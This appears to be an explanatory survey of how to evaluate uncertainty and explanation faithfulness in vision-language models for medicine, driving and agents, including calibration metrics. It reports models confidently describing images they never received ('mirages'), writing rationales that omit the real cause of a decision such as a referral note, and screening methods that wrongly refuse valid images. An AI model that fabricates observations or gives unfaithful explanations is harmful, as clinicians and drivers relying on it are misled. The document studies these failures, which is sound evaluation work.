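# Testing whether multimodal models signal the right amount of doubt and explain their decisions faithfully in driving, medicine and agent planning

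## What it means for a model to be suitably uncertain and for its explanation to be faithful

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in text. People show them rashes and X-rays and ask for a diagnosis, and closely related systems plan the path of a car or operate a phone. These systems usually give a reason for their diagnosis or action, and often a level of confidence. Evaluators want to know whether the confidence suits the case and whether the stated reason is the real one.

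Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, show a photograph of a skin growth and the diagnoses that six dermatologists gave for it. Three ranked hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first, though one of them tied it with a skin tag and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One listed only melanoma. The other two ranked different conditions first. When Stutz and colleagues converted the lists into probabilities, hemangioma and melanoma were the two most likely diagnoses, but which of them ranked first could change depending on how the lists were plausibly interpreted.

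Now suppose a vision-language model gets the same photograph and diagnoses hemangioma with a confidence of five out of five, explaining that the growth is red, dome-shaped and sharply bordered. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used a similar format, asking commercial models for up to three ranked diagnoses per case, each with a confidence from one to five and a short clinical rationale, all in one response. Even if the imagined diagnosis is right, we can ask whether the model should have been so sure when six specialists could not agree about the same picture. We can also ask whether the colour and border led to the diagnosis, or whether something else did and the model wrote the rationale to fit.

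### From image to answer

In a typical vision-language model, one component converts the image into numerical vectors, and a language model processes these together with the words of the prompt. The language model then writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, picks one, and adds it to the text used in the next step. The same process produces the diagnosis, the "five out of five" and the rationale. A stated confidence, the certainty that a model expresses in words or as a number, is therefore also generated text, and it need not match the token probabilities. An evaluator with access to those probabilities, or to the network's activations, can compute an internal confidence from them instead.

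*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes models that write their reasoning before the answer (a "chain of thought") from models that answer first and explain afterwards. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but can still accurately describe what did. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but doesn't necessarily do so.

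A vision-language-action model outputs movements. In the driving systems that Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study, the model takes in camera images and the state of the car. It writes a description of the scene, a justification for a manoeuvre and a short label such as "lane keeping", and then outputs a planned path, a series of future positions and headings. With $o$ for the observation, $z$ for the reasoning text and $a$ for the path, the model's probabilities factor as

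$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o).$$

In the last factor, the path depends directly on the camera images as well as on the text, so the model can steer using the images alone, without its text having any influence.

An agent acts over many steps. A phone agent, for example, receives a screenshot and the history of its actions, writes some reasoning, then taps, types or asks the user a question, and receives the next screenshot. Its reasoning often stays in the history, so a mistaken belief from step two can still misdirect step ten. Confidence in a single tap is a different quantity from confidence that the whole task will succeed.

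### Ambiguity and ignorance

A model may be unable to tell hemangioma from melanoma because the photograph lacks the necessary information, or because the model can't use the information that is there. Doubt that would remain even for a perfect observer of the same input is ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt that comes from the model's own limits is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and would shrink with more knowledge or skill.

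Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between ambiguity and ignorance with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases, but a dictionary would show that the word means head, while nothing comparable exists for the coin. A single probability cannot show this difference. Every input $x$ has a true distribution $p(y \mid x)$ over the possible outcomes $y$. Ambiguity is the spread of this distribution, and a person who knew the distribution perfectly would still not know the outcome. Ignorance concerns the gap between the true distribution and the one the model has learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace this gap to a type of model that cannot represent the truth and to training data too few or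 too poor to find the best model of that type.

Whether a doubt counts as irreducible for "the same input" depends on what that input includes. A biopsy would probably settle the skin case, so a doubt that nobody can remove from the photograph is removable in a clinic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, make this point about conversational systems. A chatbot can change its own input by asking a follow-up question, so the same doubt counts as irreducible if the chatbot must answer now and as reducible if it may ask first. They also find that established definitions contradict each other on toy cases. For example, when a learner has narrowed a yes-or-no question to two hypotheses, "always yes" and "always no", definitions that measure disagreement among the surviving hypotheses put its ignorance at the maximum, while definitions that count them put it near zero.

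More data does not always remove ignorance, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes ignorance that more examples of the same kind can remove from ignorance that only data from elsewhere can remove. If a clinic lays a ruler beside every growth it suspects of being melanoma, a model may not learn from ten thousand more of the clinic's photographs whether the ruler or the growth is the sign of cancer. It would learn this from a few pictures of melanomas without a ruler. An evaluator therefore has to specify what the system sees and what it is allowed to do about its doubt before calling that doubt irreducible.

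The two kinds of doubt call for different behaviour. If the photograph is ambiguous and the model has no other information, a good answer reports that hemangioma is likely, that the picture does not exclude melanoma, and that an examination with a biopsy would decide between them. Kirchhof and colleagues likewise ask for the competing possibilities, the reason the model cannot choose between them, and what would help. Showing the same photograph to another dermatologist would help little here. If the doubt comes from ignorance, a second look at higher magnification, a search of the literature or a more expert reader may well resolve it.

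Asking the user makes sense when the request is unclear but the model could answer well once told, a combination that *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) describes as high ambiguity with low ignorance. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, so asking "which country?" is useful only if the model knows the dates. A model deciding whether to ask has to estimate how much a clarification would improve its answer, which is different from the chance that its current answer is right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same argument to agents, treating information the user left out as a source of doubt separate from gaps in the model's knowledge. Kirchhof and colleagues describe two extremes, a system that asks until the user loses interest and one that silently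 fills the gap with its own assumption.

Abstention means declining to answer or act, or handing the case to a person. It can suit either kind of doubt, provided the person has better information or judgement. A car is less able to abstain, because it will still be on the road whatever it decides. If a pedestrian at the kerb might step out, the car should choose a path that is safe either way, usually a slower one.

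Whether uncertainty is suitable therefore depends on the individual case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient cares much more about how reliable a test result is for her than about how reliable the test is on average. Calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence, is an average over many cases. A model that is right on 70% of photographs and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet it signals the same doubt about an obvious wart as about the growth that six dermatologists disagreed on. It lacks discrimination, meaning that its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

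### Plausible and faithful explanations

"Red, dome-shaped and sharply bordered" sounds like a good reason to diagnose a hemangioma, which makes it a plausible explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision. A text generator trained on explanations people wrote will learn what people accept as a reason, but nothing in that training ties its output to the workings of the model whose decisions it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, could mistake the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

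*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a medical version. A model receives a chest X-ray with the patient's notes and diagnoses pneumonia. One explanation tool highlights the hazy parts of the lung, and another highlights the word "cough" in the notes. A clinician would accept both explanations. But the highlights can look the same whether the model combined the X-ray and the notes or relied on "cough" alone because that word often accompanied pneumonia in its training data.

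Doctors' ratings of explanations therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. They also rule out users' performance as evidence. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

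Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation loses some detail of what the model did, so the practical question is how far one can rely on it, and for which tasks and inputs. This is harder to judge when a model's output varies from run to run. Some tests assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that one language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, which makes a single run weak evidence.

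### Three claims inside "faithful"

The word "faithful" covers several claims, and Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, group existing tests in a similar way. Some tests check whether the explanation names the causes that influenced the decision. If a hint in the prompt changed the answer, for example, the explanation should list the hint among its reasons. Other tests check whether the decision depends on the reasoning text, so that changing or deleting the text would change the decision.

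The remaining claim is that the explanation lets a reader predict what the model does in changed cases. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled her. In Foutter and colleagues' driving example, a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks its lane, so it should drive straight on if the tree is gone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness entirely in terms of such prediction. If a model gives different heart-disease verdicts on two patients who differ only in age, a faithful explanation should have revealed that age affected the verdict.

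A variation on the skin case shows that one of these claims can hold when another fails. The photograph now comes with a referral note that reads "melanoma suspected". Without the note, the model answers hemangioma. With it, the model writes that the border is irregular and the colour uneven, and concludes melanoma. Suppose the note prompted that description and the description then produced the diagnosis, so that removing the description changes the answer back to hemangioma. The decision then depends on the reasoning text, but the text omits the note and so fails to name the causes that mattered. A reader relying on the text would correctly expect a different diagnosis for a growth with a smooth border and even colour, but would wrongly expect the same diagnosis for this growth without the note.

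The model might instead answer "melanoma" first and then add that it followed the note. This explanation identifies the cause and supports the right prediction, but the model wrote it after answering, so the decision cannot have depended on it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, would call an omission like the missing note incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They argue that a network computes in many places at once, so a short narrative has to leave some of the computation out. "Incomplete" is a fair description, but a clinic that wants to know whether referral notes sway the diagnosis can't find out from an explanation that omits the note.

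Each of the claims is flawed as a definition. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, test whether models name their biases because they think the alternatives rest on more assumptions. Editing the reasoning text gives the model input unlike what it normally sees, and a hidden factor may drive both the text and the answer. Predicting a model's answers from its explanation assumes that the model is consistent. Even then the prediction can fail. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but denies that pigs can, because it does not count pigs as omnivores. The reader predicts the wrong answer even though the model follows its stated rule. Testing whether models name their biases is also limited, because an evaluator can only look for causes she already knows about. Mayne and colleagues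 add that hints stop affecting models' answers as the models improve, which leaves such tests with little to measure.

### Why accuracy settles neither question

Accuracy does not show whether a model is suitably uncertain. A forecaster who predicts a fair coin with 50% confidence is right only half the time, but is more suitably uncertain than a model that is right 95% of the time and always claims certainty. Where experts disagree, accuracy can even fail to show skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score the same as someone who labels at random.

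Correct answers also don't show what a model's reasons were. The pneumonia model could be correct on every patient whose notes mention a cough without ever using the X-ray. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use correct labels at all, because it should be possible to explain wrong decisions as well as right ones, and because comparison with the right answer pushes the test back towards measuring plausibility. Foutter and colleagues make a similar distinction for driving, where reasoning text can improve the planned path without reflecting how the model chose it.

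Good calibration does not make an explanation faithful either. Suppose referral notes are right in 80% of cases, and a model copies their answers, states 80% confidence, and cites borders and colours as its reasons. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its explanation is false. A model can also explain its decisions faithfully and be overconfident, for example if it truthfully reports that it relied on redness alone and claims certainty, but is wrong in 40% of cases.

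Uncertainty and faithfulness overlap when a model explains its doubt. "This could be hemangioma or melanoma" is a kind of explanation, and it can be plausible without being faithful. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that the alternatives a model lists may be ones that often appeared in similar training examples, regardless of the probabilities it assigns in the present case. For example, a model can learn to add "melanoma cannot be excluded" to its description of every mole.

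## First check: does the answer depend on the image?

A model that ends every description of a mole with "melanoma cannot be excluded" could do so without seeing a photograph. An evaluator can easily test for this by removing the photograph. This check comes first because the later tests depend on it. If a model is given no picture but diagnoses a hemangioma because the growth is "red, dome-shaped and sharply bordered", its explanation cannot be faithful, because it had no information about colour, shape or border. Any confidence it states reflects, at best, how well it can guess from the question.

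### Running the check

The evaluator asks the model each question several times with the same wording and settings, changing only the image. One run has the right image, one has no image, one has a blank image (usually black), and one has a real image from another question. It helps to test two wrong images, one from the same field, such as another patient's mole, and one from a different field, such as a street scene. The prompt should not mention the change, because models behave differently when told that an image is missing.

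The evaluator then compares the answers, the stated confidence and the explanations. If the image is missing or blank, a good response points out the problem and requests the picture. If the question is about a mole and the image is a street scene, the response should point out that the image is no use for the question. A photograph of another patient's mole is harder to score because, if the question is just "What is this growth?", the photograph is a valid input and the model should describe and diagnose the new growth. The evaluator should therefore choose replacement images whose correct answers differ from the original's, and look for diagnoses and descriptions that stay the same.

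Some answers will change between runs by chance. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), which tests whether a vision-language model steering a simulated car uses its camera, sends the true frame twice to measure this variation. The difference between the two responses sets a noise floor, and a changed image must produce a larger difference to count as having an effect. The test also substitutes random pixels, another frame from the same drive and a frame from a different drive. Comparing these might show, for example, that a model responds to the general look of a road but not to the particular frame.

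### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

A mirage is a model's confident description of an image it never received, or a confident diagnosis based on one. The term comes from *Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), who distinguish inventing the whole input from ordinary hallucination, where a model might add a false detail when describing a real image.

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with no images attached. The questions are split evenly across 20 categories, from chest X-rays and tissue slides to licence plates and paintings. A typical one asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They used GPT-5 to judge whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

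The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro read "BYR 3342" off a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail.

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models reached mirage rates of 90–100%. The companies' chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than direct access through the programming interface, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt included the words "Number of attachments: 1". A hospital would therefore need to measure the mirage rate with the prompt it actually uses. In practice, a prompt can refer to a missing image when an upload fails,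 or when one program drops the image but still passes on the message that mentions it.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were all common. The test covered only one model, and the prompt mentioned one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis. A more neutral prompt might produce milder diagnoses. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that the skew towards disease comes from training data, because people mostly collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy. The invented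 diagnosis can also change with the patient's race, sex or age stated in the prompt.

### Correct answers without images

A mirage can also contain the right answer. To see how much of a model's benchmark performance survives without images, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

MicroVQA, for example, is a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5, or about 71%. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the high end.

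The mirage score doesn't correct for chance, so it makes models look worse than they should. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so random guessing without the images would get about 20% right, which is enough to give GPT-5.1 a score of 33%. Subtracting 20 points from its accuracy both with and without the images lowers its score from 71% to 57%. The problem is bigger for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark whose test questions here were all yes-or-no. A model that answered every question correctly with the images and guessed at random without them would still score 50%.

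This also affects one of the paper's main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. The claim is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%, which random guessing nearly guarantees on yes-or-no questions. It also doesn't fit the paper's own counts for Gemini-3-Pro, which imply scores of about 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of expert medical questions. Still, most of the scores are far too high for chance to explain.

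Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. In one, they simply left the image out. In the other, they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, telling the model lowered accuracy in 23 subjects, raised it in five and made no difference in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model that behaves as if it has an image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess. This is plausible, but the extra instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways. Benchmark designers who ask a model to guess, and then remove the questions it gets right, will probably miss some questions that can be answered without an image.

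Asadi and colleagues trained a small, text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model must have learned to infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions and options, using training examples that the radiologists had not studied.

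Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. With three models, this left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks, and the ranking of the models changed on two of them. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is lower than random guessing, which suggests that the filtering itself lowers scores. B-Clean also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. Many of the remaining questions have text that suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that were used in the cleaning.

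Models may still use the images they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim otherwise. GPT-5.1 scored almost 18 percentage points higher on MicroVQA with the images than without them, so it must have used at least some of them. A model could also read pneumonia from the X-ray when there is one and guess it from the question when there isn't. A high mirage score mainly means that a benchmark is a poor test of vision. Swapping in a wrong image reveals more about the model, because a model that reads the image should change its answer.

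### Driving models

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) had found something similar in driving a year earlier. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, they introduced DriveBench, whose questions cover what nearby road users are doing, what they will do next and how the car should respond. They tested 12 models on clean images, images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and a failed camera, and completely black images.

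On questions about the car's own behaviour, people's scores fell from 69.5 with clean images to 54.1 with corrupted ones. GPT-4o's score fell only from 45.4 to 44.3, and with black images it rose to 50.0. On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score without seeing the road. GPT-3.5 did the scoring and gave credit for good explanations, so part of this stability may be due to how well GPT-4o writes.

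Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is more mixed. The table shows results for the three-option questions about how nearby objects are moving.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL clearly depended on the images. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the corruption, which would usually be correct on most roads. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, going straight was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's behaviour. They rebalanced the answers, but the questions still specified which camera an object appeared in and where it was in the frame, and a model can often guess the object's movement from that. With clean images, GPT-4o got only 25.5% of the behaviour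 questions right, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the lack of a drop with corrupted images shows very little.

The models' answers also rarely mentioned that an image was corrupted. When Xie and colleagues referred to the corruption in the question, for example with "the snowy day", several models became less accurate and more often replied that they could not tell. The models apparently had some ability to recognise the corruption but rarely used it unless the question mentioned it.

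DriveBench tests answers to questions, and a planned path might depend on the camera more or less than those answers do. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a driving agent whose planning scores hardly changed when the researchers cropped its images and added noise, replaced them with a contradictory scene or removed them. But *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a simulated run in which a car slowed for a stationary vehicle when it had camera input and carried on towards it when it didn't. Training can also change how much a model depends on its images. In *DriveAgent-R1* (2025), removing the images lowered a driving agent's accuracy by 15.8% after extra training on driving images, compared with 11.0% before. Evaluators therefore have to measure this dependence for each driving model. They can also use the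 result in later tests. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares the effect of other changes to the scene with the effect of blanking the camera.

### Looking for mirages when there is an image

Removing the image shows how a model answers without it, but not whether a particular answer given with the image present came from the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations.

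To train a probe, they needed examples of answers that ignored the image. This can't be observed directly, so as a proxy they compared each answer given with the image to the model's response without it. An answer counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer both times and the two responses used very similar words (cosine similarity above 0.7). It counted as genuine if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer. They left out the cases in between.

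This label is weak. Suppose a model would guess "no pneumonia" for any chest X-ray. If it properly examines a normal X-ray and gives the same answer in much the same words, that answer is still labelled a mirage. A probe trained on such labels may learn to recognise questions where the model's guess is usually right, or questions where the model would point out that the image is missing.

Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations by having another model paraphrase each question and training the probes on pairs with the same image and nearly the same question, where only one version led to a mirage-like answer. Across three benchmarks, a simple linear probe was right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for the other, where chance is 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses was right 65% and 52% of the time. The activations therefore carry a little information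 beyond the wording.

Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, at 92% and 77%. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the label depends on whether the two responses are alike. The researchers averaged activations over the words of the responses, so similar responses tend to produce small differences regardless of what the model did with the image.

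Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and one in which it forms something like a false image internally. They present this as a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational. Testing it would require changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the answers change.

### Screening images and training models to decline

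*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the image suits the question before releasing an answer, using a method called TC-LIA. The method first looks for blank images using simple pixel statistics. It then passes the image through CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text. At each of CLIP's 32 layers, it measures how closely the ten best-matching patches of the image fit the question. The match tends to improve in the later layers if the image is suitable, and stays fairly flat if it is unrelated. TC-LIA combines the final match and this trend into one score and blocks the answer if the score is too low. A larger version, the ensemble, adds other signals, including the vision-language model's own judgement of whether the image is relevant.

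Miah and colleagues tested this on 19,004 image–question pairs and 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. They report that mirage rates fell from 57.3–75.0% to 7.5% with TC-LIA alone and to 5.9–7.2% with the ensemble. Unusually, they calculated these rates over all pairs, including the quarter that had the right image, so the maximum possible rate was 75%. The models answered 76–100% of the pairs with unsuitable images before screening, and about 10% of those pairs got past TC-LIA.

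The "before" figures are probably somewhat high, because the models were prompted to answer directly without explanation. Ahmed and colleagues found that a similar instruction raised one model's mirage rate from 45% to 90%.

Screening also blocks good images. The ensemble rejected 19–36% of valid images, depending on the model, and the published accuracy of TC-LIA alone implies that it rejects about a third. Screening can't ensure that the model uses the image, since a correctly matched X-ray would pass even if the model answered from the question alone.

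Ahmed and colleagues instead try to fix the model, starting from an argument about why mirages arise. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. Standard training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answer. The best possible model that ignores images does worse on this measure than the best possible model that uses them by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

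The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the image as well. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, and training does little to favour a model that uses the image over one that ignores it. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

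Their remedy has two stages. The first takes the component that passes image information to the language model and trains it to match each question with its correct image among several candidates. The second, which they call support completion, shows the model each question four times. The model learns to answer when the question comes with its valid image and to decline when the image is blank, a wrong one from the same field or a wrong one from another field.

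They trained ten models this way, some of them several times with different random seeds. Before training, when the image was unsuitable, the models answered 45–88% of questions as if it supported the question. Afterwards they did so for 3–18%. Training on both blank and mismatched images seems to be essential. In experiments on one model, training on valid images alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%, and adding general practice at refusing unanswerable questions still left it at 77%. Adding only blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still answered 92% of questions paired with mismatched images.

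Here too, models wrongly refused some valid images, and the rate varied a lot between training runs. The table gives each rate as a share of either the unsuitable or the valid images. The rows come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Unsuitable images answered, before | After | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC-LIA alone (Miah and colleagues) | 76–100% | 10% | about a third |
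| Ensemble (Miah and colleagues) | 76–100% | 8–10% | 19–36% |
| Two-stage training (Ahmed and colleagues) | 45–88% | 3–18% | 4–25% over four runs of one model; 44% in one run of another |

In the run with 44% refusals, accuracy on valid images also fell from 53% to 36%. The table may somewhat overstate the number of remaining mirages because the automated judge was too strict. People who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of its mirage labels.

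Both methods handle blank images almost perfectly but do much worse with wrong images from the same field. In Ahmed and colleagues' main test model, training cut the mirage rate from 74% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 38% to 24% on same-field images. On ReXVQA, TC-LIA's score was no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another patient's. This may be partly unavoidable, because any chest X-ray fits a question about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and nothing in the pixels reveals that it belongs to someone else. A hospital would have to catch that error by comparing patient identifiers before the image reaches the model.

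## Getting a confidence figure from the model and scoring it

Even a model that uses the image can be much too sure of its answers. To test for this, an evaluator collects a confidence figure with every answer and checks each figure against whether the answer was right. The usual scores apply to a single answer that is known to be right or wrong, so they don't directly cover cases where experts disagree or tasks with many steps.

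### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it to follow its answer with a number, for example from 1 to 10, or a word such as "likely". This works with any model, including closed models, which users can reach only through a company's interface. Some prompts ask for several guesses with a probability for each, or warn the model that it will be penalized for confident mistakes.

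Another way is to read the token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator takes the log-probability $z_k$ that the model gives to each option letter at the point where it answers, and rescales these so that they sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j)}.$$

Reading confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers doesn't require the model to generate extra text. Some closed models make these probabilities available, and *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used them from GPT-4o through its interface. The method is harder to use with open-ended answers because a model may split its probability between "pneumonia" and "lung infection", even when both mean the same thing.

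An evaluator can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and measure how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers are "hemangioma", the confidence is 70%. For open-ended questions, another model first groups the answers that mean the same thing. Sampling works with closed models too, but a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%.

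An evaluator with access to a model's weights can instead train a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether its answer is right. The classifier must be trained on questions with known answers.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, counted the output tokens that several of these methods use on medical image questions. The first five rows of the table give the average counts.

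| Method | Possible with a closed model? | Output tokens per question (closed-ended / open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Yes | 26 / 40 |
| Stated number after written reasoning | Yes | 138 / 141 |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | Yes | 92 / 92 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | Yes | 29 / 72 |
| Agreement among 10 samples with written reasoning | Yes | 1,462 / 1,445 |
| Token probabilities | If the interface returns them | None extra |
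| Classifier on activations | No | None extra, but usually another pass through the model |

Sampling appears to take surprisingly little compute here because the answers are only a few words long. The counts also leave out the image, which the model may have to process again for every sample.

### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin $B_m$ she takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

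$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr).$$

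A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Always saying 50% earns exactly 0.25, whatever the questions, which makes a useful baseline.

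Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right on 70 of 100 questions. All its answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Changing every 90% to 70% lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.21, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because the confidence is still the same for every answer, so it can't help anyone find the 30 mistakes.

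Another model is also right 70% of the time, but its confidence figure is 99% when it is right and 91% when it is wrong. Its ECE is worse, at about 0.27, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. An evaluator who noticed the pattern could make the model perfectly calibrated too by relabelling 99% as 100% and 91% as 0%. Relabelling can repair calibration, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that were given the same figure.

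The Brier score reflects both properties. If all answers in a bin share the same confidence, it splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy. For the model that always says 90%, these are 0.04, 0 and 0.21. Relabelling removes only the first.

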